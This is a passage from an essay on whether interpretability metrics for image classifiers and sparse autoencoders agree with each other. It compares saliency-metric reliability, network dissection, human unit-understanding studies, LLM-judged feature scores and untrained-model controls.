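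A count of concept detectors and a DiffROAR score may measure the same quantity, in which case systematic disagreement between them means at least one is inaccurate. But the count may instead measure how a network arranges its concepts, while the score measures how informative its gradients are. In that case, the two could disagree and both be right.

To decide between these readings, researchers need a theory of how the properties relate. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends stating such a theory before designing any test. A nomological network is a web of expected relations between constructs and observable results, and a construct gets its meaning from its place in it. His example is reasoning in language models. A theory of human abilities predicts that reasoning scores rise with working memory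 scores, and other work suggests reasoning scores should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers can then check whether the scores of many models fit these expectations.

Freiesleben prefers this account to one that requires a construct to really exist and cause the differences in test scores, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. He writes about the capabilities of language models, but the approach would also suit interpretability. A simple network might consist of the claims that people can predict a model's outputs better when it has more concept detectors, that they can also do so when it has a higher DiffROAR score, and that neither relation is merely a result of higher accuracy. If the data contradicted these claims, either the metrics or the theory could be wrong, and no general rule determines which. Freiesleben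 would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since machine learning researchers have only recently begun to validate them properly. For interpretability, the theory is at least as doubtful as the metrics, because researchers don't yet agree on what "interpretability" means.

Agreement between metrics can be much stronger evidence that one shared property improved than that several separate properties all improved. In the toy calculation with independent errors, four favourable metrics raised the probability of one hypothesis to 0.98 because all four measured the same property. Suppose instead that each metric measures a separate property, and that the four properties vary independently, each with a prior probability of 0.5 of having improved. Each favourable result then raises only the probability of its own hypothesis, to 0.73, and the probability that the treatment improved all four properties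 is $0.73^4$, or about 0.28.

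## How often do interpretability metrics disagree, and what does disagreement show?

Agreement between metrics is evidence only if the metrics could have disagreed, so it matters how often they do. Metrics for saliency maps often disagree, even when researchers designed them to measure the same thing. Claims about whole networks can also depend on the measure. Deeper and newer image classifiers score higher on counts of concept detectors, but people don't find the units of newer classifiers any easier to understand. Disagreement can mean that the measurements are noisy, a metric is invalid or the metrics measure different properties, and finding out which usually takes further tests.

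### One network and 10,000 images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested three metrics for the faithfulness of saliency maps. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and made maps for all 10,000 test images with four saliency methods. Sensitivity is the size of the input gradient, and gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance back from the output through the layers, and SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory to divide the credit for the output among the pixels. As a control, they added an edge detector, whose maps look like those of some saliency methods but don't depend on the network.

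Two of the metrics delete pixels in order of relevance and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If $f(x^{(k)})$ is the probability after $k$ deletions, the score for an image after $L$ deletions is the area over the perturbation curve,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right).$$

The probability should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are deleted first, so a high score is good. If the least relevant pixels are deleted first, it should barely change, and a low score is good. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9. If deleting the three most relevant pixels one at a time lowers it to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.2, the score is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7)/4, or 0.375. If deleting the three least relevant pixels instead leaves it at 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.8, the score is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4, or 0.05.

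The third metric changes one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's relevance with the resulting drop in probability. All three metrics require a replacement for each deleted pixel, and Tomsett and colleagues used the data set's mean colour in one version and random colours in another.

They then asked whether a metric ranks the saliency methods in the same order on every image. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters, answers this if one treats each image as a rater:

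$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when every image gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often call values below 0.65 unreliable, so a reliable metric can have an observed disagreement of at most 35% of $D_e$. The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, for deleting the 100 most relevant pixels and filling in the mean colour. Leaving out the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, reduced that value to 0.37. The lowest value for any metric was 0.04.

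A low alpha is a reason not to choose a saliency method by its score on a few images. It is weaker evidence against the average over all 10,000 images, because much of the variation between images cancels out. But the averages also disagreed. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best with the mean colour and SHAP did best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input coming last.

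Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes for the reversal. First, an edge detector gives low relevance to large patches of even colour, and painting over these patches removes little information. Second, gradient times input and SHAP produce negative relevance, so their lowest-ranked pixels are those they mark as evidence against the predicted class. On these maps, deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first did more damage than deleting pixels at random, except on the 1,600 images the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less.

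The correlations between metrics, computed over the test images for each saliency method, also varied widely:

| Metrics compared | Sensitivity | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, mean colour and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
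| Single-pixel metric and most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel metric and least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |

The top row compares two variants of one metric that delete the same pixels in the same order, yet they correlate at only 0.57 to 0.77. Correlations between different metrics range from −0.22 to 0.77.

A low score is good when the least relevant pixels are deleted first, so two metrics that agree about which maps are good should correlate negatively in the second and fourth rows. Tomsett and colleagues do not mention reversing the sign. If they did not reverse it, the 0.77 for SHAP is a disagreement, since maps that did well on one metric tended to do badly on the other, and the small negative values in the last row are weak agreement. One likely reason for the SHAP disagreement is that some images are fragile, so the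 probability falls quickly whichever pixels are deleted.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that, because they tested one network on one data set, their results can show only that such metrics are sometimes unreliable. Others have since run similar tests on more networks and metrics.

### Larger comparisons of saliency metrics

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) extended the test to more metrics and several image data sets. Alpha was fairly low for most metrics, and a metric that was consistent on one data set was not always consistent on another. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) cites a review of seven saliency methods in which none ranked best on every metric.

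A metric's consistency depends partly on the network and the task, and it isn't always low. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) joined four photographs into a mosaic, two of them from a target class, and measured how much of a map's positive relevance fell on those two. For ResNet-50, consistency (alpha) was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all the ImageNet classes. For VGG-11, an older and smaller classifier, it stayed below 0.6.

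Consistent metrics can still disagree. B-cos, a type of network with built-in saliency maps, scored well on the precision metric because most of its positive relevance fell on the right photographs. But its specificity was close to zero because it assigns almost no negative relevance to the other photographs. Fresz and colleagues judged by eye that their metrics usually ranked the saliency methods differently, but did not test this formally.

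Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran a much larger comparison called LATEC, with 17 saliency methods and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability under small changes, and three measure complexity, or how concise a map is. For each saliency method, they tested whether metrics of the same kind ranked it more similarly than chance would predict. On images, the metrics passed this test in a large majority of cases for three methods, including Kernel SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including gradient times input. Random rankings would pass about 10% of the time.

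Researchers who use only one or two metrics can't see this disagreement, and their choice of metric may determine their results. Klein and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement hardly depended on the architecture or the data set, so researchers can't avoid the problem by choosing a different network.

The three complexity metrics almost never disagreed, but Klein and colleagues suspect that all three are wrong in the same way. The metrics treat each pixel separately and ignore its position, so a map of scattered single pixels counts as simple. Grad-CAM's heatmaps, which highlight one compact region, count as complex, though most viewers would surely find the compact region a simpler explanation.

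The explanations themselves can also be unstable. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, retrained models on 100 random splits of each data set, using tabular data instead of images, and compared the rankings of the most important features. The rankings often changed from one split to the next, different explanation methods disagreed on the same split, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings. The scores a metric gives to explanations therefore reflect this variation as well as any from the metric itself.

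Most of these studies compare saliency methods instead of networks, so their rates of disagreement don't carry over directly to the distillation results. Two metrics may disagree about whether SHAP or Grad-CAM is better for ResNet-18 and still agree that distillation improves the gradient maps. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) gives some reason to expect such agreement for very similar networks. It found that the rankings of saliency methods varied greatly across architectures, data sets and evaluation procedures but barely changed between checkpoints of one training run. A distilled network and one trained from scratch are less alike than two such checkpoints, so how often metrics disagree about them has to be measured separately.

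### Are newer networks easier to understand?

Bau and colleagues used network dissection to rank whole architectures. *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) lists five of them, from most to least interpretable, as ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The two deepest and newest networks rank highest and the oldest ranks lowest, although GoogLeNet ranks below VGG-16, which has fewer layers. On this evidence, progress in image classification also made networks more interpretable.

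*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measures how well people understand individual units. In a forced-choice task, a participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant also sees two new photographs, and has to say which activates the unit strongly and which weakly. If the unit responds to feathers, for example, a participant who works this out will pick the photograph that shows a bird. The unit's score is the proportion of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5.

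The reference images are either natural photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images called feature visualisations. An algorithm creates each feature visualisation by adjusting an image step by step until it activates the unit as strongly as possible.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Two had trained on 400 million images from the web instead of about a million from ImageNet. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units and analyzed only the 76,000 responses that passed their checks for careless or repeat participants. With natural reference images, people answered about 80% of the questions correctly for every network. Larger networks and more training data did not improve the scores, and the newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about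 60% to 85% and had no relation to the scores with natural images. With synthetic images, the more accurate networks tended to score lower.

Zimmermann and colleagues also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. With synthetic images, people understood the adversarially trained network's units significantly better than the ordinary network's, and better than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. With natural images, they found no such gain, and most differences between networks were not significant. Natural images were still far more helpful than synthetic ones for the adversarially trained network. So adversarial training seems to have made the units easier to illustrate with synthetic images, but there is little sign that it made them easier to understand with natural images.

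The study could have missed small effects, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, which they considered practically relevant. The 80% also comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs are among those that activate the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Scores fell sharply when the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, and fell almost to chance with synthetic reference images.

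The human test is hard to compare with the ranking by concept detectors, so it doesn't clearly overturn that ranking. Of the five ranked networks, only GoogLeNet was also in the human test, which used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 instead of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161. Network dissection usually examines the last convolutional layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from layers throughout each network. Units that are clear to people but whose concepts have no label in Broden also count only in the human test.

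The most important difference is that network dissection counts the units that detect concepts, while the human test averages over units. Suppose 20% of the units are concept detectors in both a 500-unit layer and a 2,000-unit layer. The narrow layer has 100 detectors and the wide one has 400, even though a typical unit is equally clear in both. Newer networks could therefore have more concept detectors without being any easier to understand one unit at a time.

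Running network dissection on the 767 units that have human scores would test more directly whether people understand concept detectors better than other units. Zimmermann and colleagues did try to predict the human scores from activation patterns. They found no reliable relation between a unit's score and how concentrated its activation is in one part of the image, or how few images activate it.

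### A case where the measures agreed

Li and colleagues found that a method using no concept labels agreed much more closely with network dissection. For each image, they made a saliency map from each of more than 80 classifiers and averaged the maps into a consensus. A network's consensus score is the similarity between its maps and the consensus, averaged over the images. A high score means the network relies on the same parts of the picture as most other networks.

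| Network | Network dissection, rank | User study, rank (score) | Consensus with LIME maps, rank (score) | Consensus with SmoothGrad maps, rank (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1 | 2 (1.625) | 2 (0.846) | 2 (0.037) |
| DenseNet-161 | 2 | 1 (1.715) | 1 (0.849) | 1 (0.038) |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 3 (1.585) | 3 (0.821) | 3 (0.030) |
| GoogLeNet | 4 | 4 (1.170) | 4 (0.734) | 4 (0.026) |
| AlexNet | 5 | 5 (0.840) | 5 (0.594) | 5 (0.021) |

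LIME finds important regions by fitting a simple model to the network's responses to altered images, and SmoothGrad averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image. Both ranked the five networks in the same order as the user study, which differs from the network-dissection ranking only by a swap of the top two. Five networks can be ordered in 120 ways, and only five of these match a given ranking or differ from it by one swap of neighbours, so a match this close would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

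The agreement may partly reflect the fact that some of the five networks are better classifiers, since the consensus score had a correlation of about 0.8 with accuracy across 81 ImageNet classifiers. Li and colleagues themselves call the link with interpretability "coincidental". Their user study also placed GoogLeNet well behind ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, which is hard to reconcile with the human test of Zimmermann and colleagues. Even two measures that both rely on human subjects can give different impressions of the same family of networks.

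### Changing the labelled images

The result of network dissection also depends on which images people have labelled. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues dissected a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. They did this separately with two parts of Broden, ADE20k (which mostly shows scenes) and Pascal. Of the 123 units they labelled both ways, 60 received very different labels. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Other differences were harmless, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

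A unit might respond to both pool tables and horses, in which case both labels would be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this but note that the score for the other data set's label was usually below 0.04, the original cut-off for a detector. They found a similar problem with concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer that correspond to a concept. For 32 concepts, they learned one direction from each data set. Each direction usually identified the concept well in its own data set, but the average cosine similarity between the two was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They suspect the cause is that the data sets contain different mixes of images. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

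This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say what a particular unit does, but less so for a comparison of totals, because half the labels can change while the number of detectors stays about the same. Han and colleagues used the same labelled images for every network, so their comparison holds at least for Broden. Repeating the count with ADE20k and Pascal would be an easy first test of whether the distilled network also has more detectors with other labelled images.

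Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether people can use explanations made of many concepts. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when given 8 concepts, but 57% when given 32. Most of the 125 participants wanted no more than 32. A higher detector count may therefore not mean a more usable explanation.

### Automated scores for language models

Similar disagreements occur in research on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope these features are easier to interpret than single units, and they compare autoencoder architectures by how interpretable the features seem.

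Two common measures are reconstruction error and sparsity, meaning how few features are active at once. Both are proxies, since neither measures what a feature means. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders can do well on such proxies and still detect only a small fraction of the true features.

More direct scores use language models as judges. One model describes a feature based on text that activates it, and another uses this description to predict where the feature will be active. Van der Ben and colleagues examined four metrics of this kind. In simulation, the judge predicts the activation for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the judge sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. In fuzzing, it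 decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. Purity measures whether high activations occur only with the described concept.

They ran the metrics on autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and took the Pythia autoencoders from SAEBench, a public benchmark of 2025. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. To measure how stable a feature's score was, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC),

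$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. If the variances are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which counts as good. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the scores are no more consistent than chance. For Pythia-160M, the values were:

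| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Drawing different passages from the same texts was enough to change how the features ranked. The collection of texts and the draw of passages together accounted for more of the variance than the autoencoder's architecture did, on every metric and for both language models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% and the architecture for less than 7%. Architecture's share was highest for detection on Apertus-8B, at 11%, compared with 50% for the collection of texts.

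The metrics also disagreed about the architectures. On Pythia-160M, the largest gap between two architectures was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the same two differed by only 0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing.

van der Ben and colleagues conclude that a study with one collection of texts and one draw can't reliably attribute a difference in scores to the architecture. That may be too strong for averages. With 250 features whose random errors are independent, the error in the mean is only about a sixteenth of the error in a single score, and the researchers themselves found that most mean scores were stable. The choice of texts is a bigger problem because it can move the mean itself. The average simulation score for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections. Comparing figures from two papers that used different texts is therefore unsafe, while a comparison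 within one paper can be sound if it uses the same texts and enough features for every architecture.

These results come from one layer of each language model and a single judge, and van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that the results hold more generally. The researchers also tested only the reliability of the scores, not their validity.

### Noise, invalid metrics and distinct properties

When two metrics disagree, the simplest explanation is noise. A researcher can test for it by repeating the measurement with new training runs, images or draws. If the disagreement changes direction between repetitions, or shrinks towards zero as the researcher averages the scores, noise is enough to explain it.

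Noise also limits how well two metrics can correlate. If the metrics have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$ and their random errors are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that error-free scores would have. On Pythia-160M, the ICC across draws was 0.178 for detection and 0.349 for fuzzing. Even if the two metrics measured exactly the same property, their scores from separate single draws would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.178 \times 0.349}$, or about 0.25. Someone who saw that correlation and concluded that detection and fuzzing measure different things would be making a mistake. If many repeated draws raised the reliability of both averages to 0.9 and the correlation stayed at 0.25, noise could no longer explain it.

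If metrics still disagree when the measurements are repeated, one of them may be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is meant to. Averaging can't fix this. The best evidence of invalidity comes from cases where the right answer is known. An edge detector makes its maps without using the network, so they can't be faithful to it. Yet a metric that deletes the least relevant pixels first gave the edge detector one of the best scores when deleted pixels were filled with the mean colour. This is strong evidence against at least that version of the metric.

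Artificial data can supply more such cases. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) compares saliency maps with differences in feature importance that the designers already know. A metric that gave high scores to maps that ranked features in the wrong order would be suspect. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a metric may work on simple images and fail on photographs. Tomsett and colleagues tried to build images with known saliency maps, but they had to use very simple networks, and the results did not match those from more complex networks.

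The remaining possibility is that both metrics are sound but measure different properties. To support this, a researcher has to show that each metric is reliable and passes tests with known answers, and that the disagreement recurs in the same direction in new networks. The case is stronger if each metric also predicts something the other does not, because otherwise "they measure different things" could explain any disagreement. For example, a count of concept detectors might predict how many of a network's units people can name, while DiffROAR might predict how well people can use gradient maps to find the part of an image that matters.

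A well-chosen comparison can sometimes separate these explanations. A language-model feature that scores well on general web text and badly on computer code may be specific to web text, in which case the change in score is real. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore also compared the Pile with C4, two collections they regard as similar general web text. The ten features that scored highest on simulation in each collection still overlapped less than chance would predict. Specialised features can hardly explain that, so noise in the sampling of texts is the more likely cause.

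The conflict over scale seems most likely to arise because the metrics measure different properties, since the total number of concept detectors and the clarity of an average unit can change independently. This is a conjecture until someone applies both measures to the same units. The conflict over distillation is harder to classify because Czufarow and Babin reported no repeated runs, and the other explanations have little support until noise is ruled out.

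## When do metrics agree for reasons other than interpretability?

All four measures that Han and colleagues applied to image classifiers favoured the distilled network. This may be because distillation makes networks more interpretable, but other causes would produce the same agreement. The published results rule out some of these causes but not others.

### Three measures that start from input gradients

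Three of the four measures use almost the same gradients. Han and colleagues computed the saliency maps for both the five-band scores and DiffROAR with one function from Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks. That function takes the gradient of the network's output for a class, and the third measure, the pictures of loss gradients, shows a closely related quantity. If distillation makes input gradients cleaner for any reason, all three measures can improve together. The fourth measure, the detector count, uses the activations of units, so the study has closer to two families of measures than four. The text experiment also belongs to the gradient family because it used Integrated Gradients.

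Different saliency methods may agree because they compute similar things. ε-LRP and one version of DeepLIFT have their own rules for passing relevance back from the output to the pixels, but *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that both amount to ordinary backpropagation with a modified gradient. It also proves that several gradient-based methods are closely related or even equivalent under certain conditions.

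The five-band scores check the gradient against a heatmap drawn by the program that made the images, while DiffROAR checks it using the accuracy of retrained networks. Because the two methods differ, their agreement makes it less likely that the gain comes only from the cartoon cells or the retraining. But it doesn't show that distillation changed anything besides the gradient. On BlockMNIST, for example, standard and adversarially trained networks relied on the same digit and differed only in how clearly their gradients showed it.

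### The same predictions with different gradients

Logit gradients can change completely while a network's predictions stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove this in a few lines. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit. The new probabilities are

$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{\exp(z_k + g(x))}{\sum_j \exp(z_j + g(x))} = \frac{\exp(g(x))\exp(z_k)}{\exp(g(x))\sum_j \exp(z_j)} = p_k,$$

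so every prediction is exactly what it was before. But the gradient of each logit is now $\nabla_x z_k + \nabla_x g$. Since $g$ can be any function, $\nabla_x g$ can be any pattern of pixels.

One possible choice is $g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$, half the sum of the squared pixel values, whose gradient is the image itself. In the earlier four-pixel example, the image was $(3, 0, 4, 0)$, and the gradient $(0, 0.4, 0.3, 0)$ had an alignment score of 2.4 out of a possible 5. Adding this $g$ changes the gradient to $(3, 0.4, 4.3, 0)$ and raises the score to 4.98. The network now looks almost perfectly aligned, but it classifies every image as it did before.

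A large multiple of the same $g$ would also raise DiffROAR on handwritten digits, which are white on black. The pixels with the largest gradients would be the digit's strokes and those with the smallest would be the black background, so a network retrained on the top-ranked pixels would easily outperform one retrained on the bottom-ranked ones. The logit gradient would also look like the digit when plotted. Three gradient measures would then agree on an improvement unrelated to how the network classifies images. The detector count would stay the same, because the units' activations would not change.

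Loss gradients escape this particular change. The loss gradient is a sum of logit gradients weighted by the network's errors, $p_k - y_k$, so after the change it is

$$\sum_k (p_k - y_k)(\nabla_x z_k + \nabla_x g) = \nabla_x L + \nabla_x g \sum_k (p_k - y_k) = \nabla_x L.$$

The last sum is zero because the probabilities and the label each add up to one. An alignment score that uses the difference between two logits is similarly unaffected by $g$, which cancels in the subtraction.

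Srinivas and Fleuret found that loss gradients can be altered in a different way, by adding a very fine ripple to the loss. A sine wave of height $\epsilon$ and frequency $m$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change the gradient by $m\epsilon$ at every pixel. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss barely changes, while each pixel's gradient can change by up to 10. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a ripple. The shift in the logits is more of a worry because it leaves the training loss unchanged.

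Ordinary training, label smoothing and the distillation in the main comparison all compare softmax probabilities with a target, so their losses don't depend on $g$. This holds even if the logits are first divided by a temperature $T$, because $g/T$ cancels in the same way. Two students with identical probabilities could therefore have different five-band scores, assuming Captum's function received the logits, which a standard ResNet-18 outputs. Something else must determine $g$ in practice, such as the architecture or the starting weights, and a new training method could affect it by accident.

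The best reply is that the proof concerns what could happen, while the plain gradient does well in practice. The gradient passed tests in which researchers randomised a network's parameters or labels, so it depends on what the network has learned. But it could still reflect parts of the logits that play no role in classification.

### Overlap with regions that people marked

Detector counts and localisation scores both depend on overlap with regions that people marked. The five-band scores work the same way, except that a program marks the regions according to its designers' instructions.

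This standard can penalise a faithful explanation. Suppose a network recognises cows mainly by the grass around them. In one photograph the cow covers 30% of the picture, and a faithful saliency map puts 10% of its relevance on the cow. This map's relevance mass accuracy is 0.10, while a map spread evenly over the picture would get 0.30. The faithful map scores lower even though it correctly reveals a flaw in the network.

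A map can also score well without reflecting the network at all. The edge detector is an example. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) shows that its maps look much like those of some saliency methods. If half of the edges in the photograph belong to the cow, the edge detector scores about 0.50. A viewer would probably also find its map well aligned with the picture, so both measures would favour a map that contains no information about the network.

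An edge detector gives the same map for every network, so it can't by itself explain why a distilled network scores higher than one trained from scratch. But a training method might make the gradients more like an edge map. Han and colleagues' case for the loss gradients is that they follow the edges of objects more closely after distillation, but they would also do so if they had become more like an edge map.

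One could argue that overlap with objects is the right goal. Han and colleagues note that many studies consider a network interpretable if its activations centre on the object. On that definition, agreement between detector counts and localisation scores is good evidence, but only that the network has become more object-centric. Finding out whether a network relies on background such as grass requires a faithful map, and neither measure tests faithfulness.

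The problem also affects some measures more than others. Broden has labels for sky and for whole scenes, so a network that relies on the background may have fewer object detectors without having fewer detectors in total. DiffROAR uses only class labels, so a map that highlights grass can score well if grass helps to identify cows. The detector count and DiffROAR have the least in common, since the count uses no input gradients and DiffROAR uses no marked regions. Agreement between them would be the hardest to attribute to something the measures share, but no network in the study has both scores.

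### More accurate networks

Metrics can also agree because they all respond to some other property of the network, such as accuracy. Distillation usually raises accuracy, and learning more about the data may give a network tidier gradients and clearer units.

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, tested this idea on 25 tabular datasets. They lowered the accuracy of classifiers by giving them less and less training data, and used methods such as SHAP to rank the input features by importance. They repeated each step on 200 resampled versions of the data and measured how similar the rankings were to each other. They also measured how often the top three features came out in their most common order, which sets an upper limit on how often the top-three order can be correct. Both measures rose with accuracy.

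The two rising scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because both measure consistency and would tend to move together anyway. Less training data could also make the rankings less consistent even if accuracy stayed the same. Gan and colleagues, who also used tabular data, found that more accurate models did not have more stable rankings.

For the detector count, the distillation data contain a good reply:

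| Network (ResNet-18) | Accuracy (%) | Total detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 69.94 | 275 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 70.13 | 219 |
| Distilled, weight 0.5, temperature 1 | 71.17 | 277 |
| Distilled, weight 0.9, temperature 4 | 69.59 | 298 |
| Distilled, weight 0.9, temperature 8 | 68.91 | 318 |
| Distilled, weight 0.9, temperature 16 | 69.54 | 325 |

Label smoothing raised accuracy and reduced the number of detectors, while three of the distilled students were less accurate than the scratch model and had 23 to 50 more detectors. Across the twelve combinations of weight and temperature that Han and colleagues tried, the correlation between accuracy and the number of detectors is about −0.2. With so few networks, that is close to no relation, and it does not suggest that higher accuracy produces more detectors.

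This reply covers only the detector count, because Han and colleagues didn't compute five-band scores or DiffROAR for the label-smoothed network or the less accurate students. They also don't report how accurately the networks in those two tests classified their images. In the text experiment, the student with the better word scores was also more accurate. Higher accuracy could therefore still explain the gains on every measure except the detector count.

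### Smoother gradients and less confident networks

Other evidence suggests that gradient measures follow the smoothness of the gradients and don't simply follow accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret trained a ResNet-18 in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was ordinary training, and the second added a penalty for large input gradients. The third used score matching, which trains the logits to also model what the images in each class look like. The fourth, anti-score-matching, pushed the logits away from such a model.

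They then compared the networks in three ways. First, in a pixel-removal test, they replaced the pixels that each network's gradients marked as least relevant and measured the resulting accuracy. Second, they looked at the gradients themselves. Third, they generated images by starting from random pixels and adjusting them to raise the logit of a class, then tested whether a separate classifier could recognise the images.

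| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) | Pixel-removal test | Gradients judged by eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 | In between | In between |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 | Among the best two | Clearer |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 | Among the best two | Clearer |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 | Worst | Noisiest |

All three measures favoured the same two networks. Accuracy can't be the reason, because the ordinary network was the most accurate. The two favoured networks share a training term that acts on the input gradients. A researcher who saw only the agreement might conclude that penalising large gradients makes networks more interpretable in general, but the evidence concerns only one family of measures.

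Srinivas and Fleuret used all four networks' gradients to explain the ordinary network. On the pixel-removal test, the gradients of the two smoother networks did better than the ordinary network's own. Another network's gradients contain no direct information about how the ordinary one works, so the test probably measures partly which pixels tend to matter in such images for any network.

Smoother gradients give better maps to people who use gradient maps, but the benefit may not extend further. In a human test by Zimmermann and colleagues, adversarial training made units easier to understand from synthetic images, which an algorithm creates with gradients, but not from natural photographs.

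Confidence could similarly affect pictures of loss gradients, since these gradients shrink as a network becomes more confident. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that for highly confident predictions, the loss gradient is so close to zero that noise can easily dominate it. A less confident network could therefore have cleaner pictures just because its gradients are larger relative to the noise.

Distilled networks seem to be slightly less confident. On images that every network classified correctly, Han and colleagues measured an entropy over all 1,000 classes of 0.49 for the scratch model, 0.54 for a distilled network and 3.35 for a label-smoothed network. If lower confidence were responsible for the cleaner pictures, label smoothing should have cleaned them up much more than distillation did, but Han and colleagues don't show loss gradients for label smoothing.

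### Scores for untrained language models

A negative control is a case where the property being measured should be absent, so a valid metric should give a low score. An untrained network is a natural negative control for claims about what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

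They compared trained Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. One was the model before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They also included a noise control, in which each word received a new random code every time it appeared, so no feature could respond to it consistently.

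For each version and layer, they trained an autoencoder and scored 100 of its features by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether marked words fit a feature's description. The score is an AUROC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

The noise control scored near 0.5, while the random and trained models had similar scores in many settings. In an untrained Pythia-6.9b, a feature that responds to "old" scored 0.971. In a version with random weights, one that responds to "vegetables" scored 0.960. Even a bad description can score well. A third feature, also from a model with random weights, scored 0.946 with the description "polite expressions of gratitude", although its example passages share only the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir".

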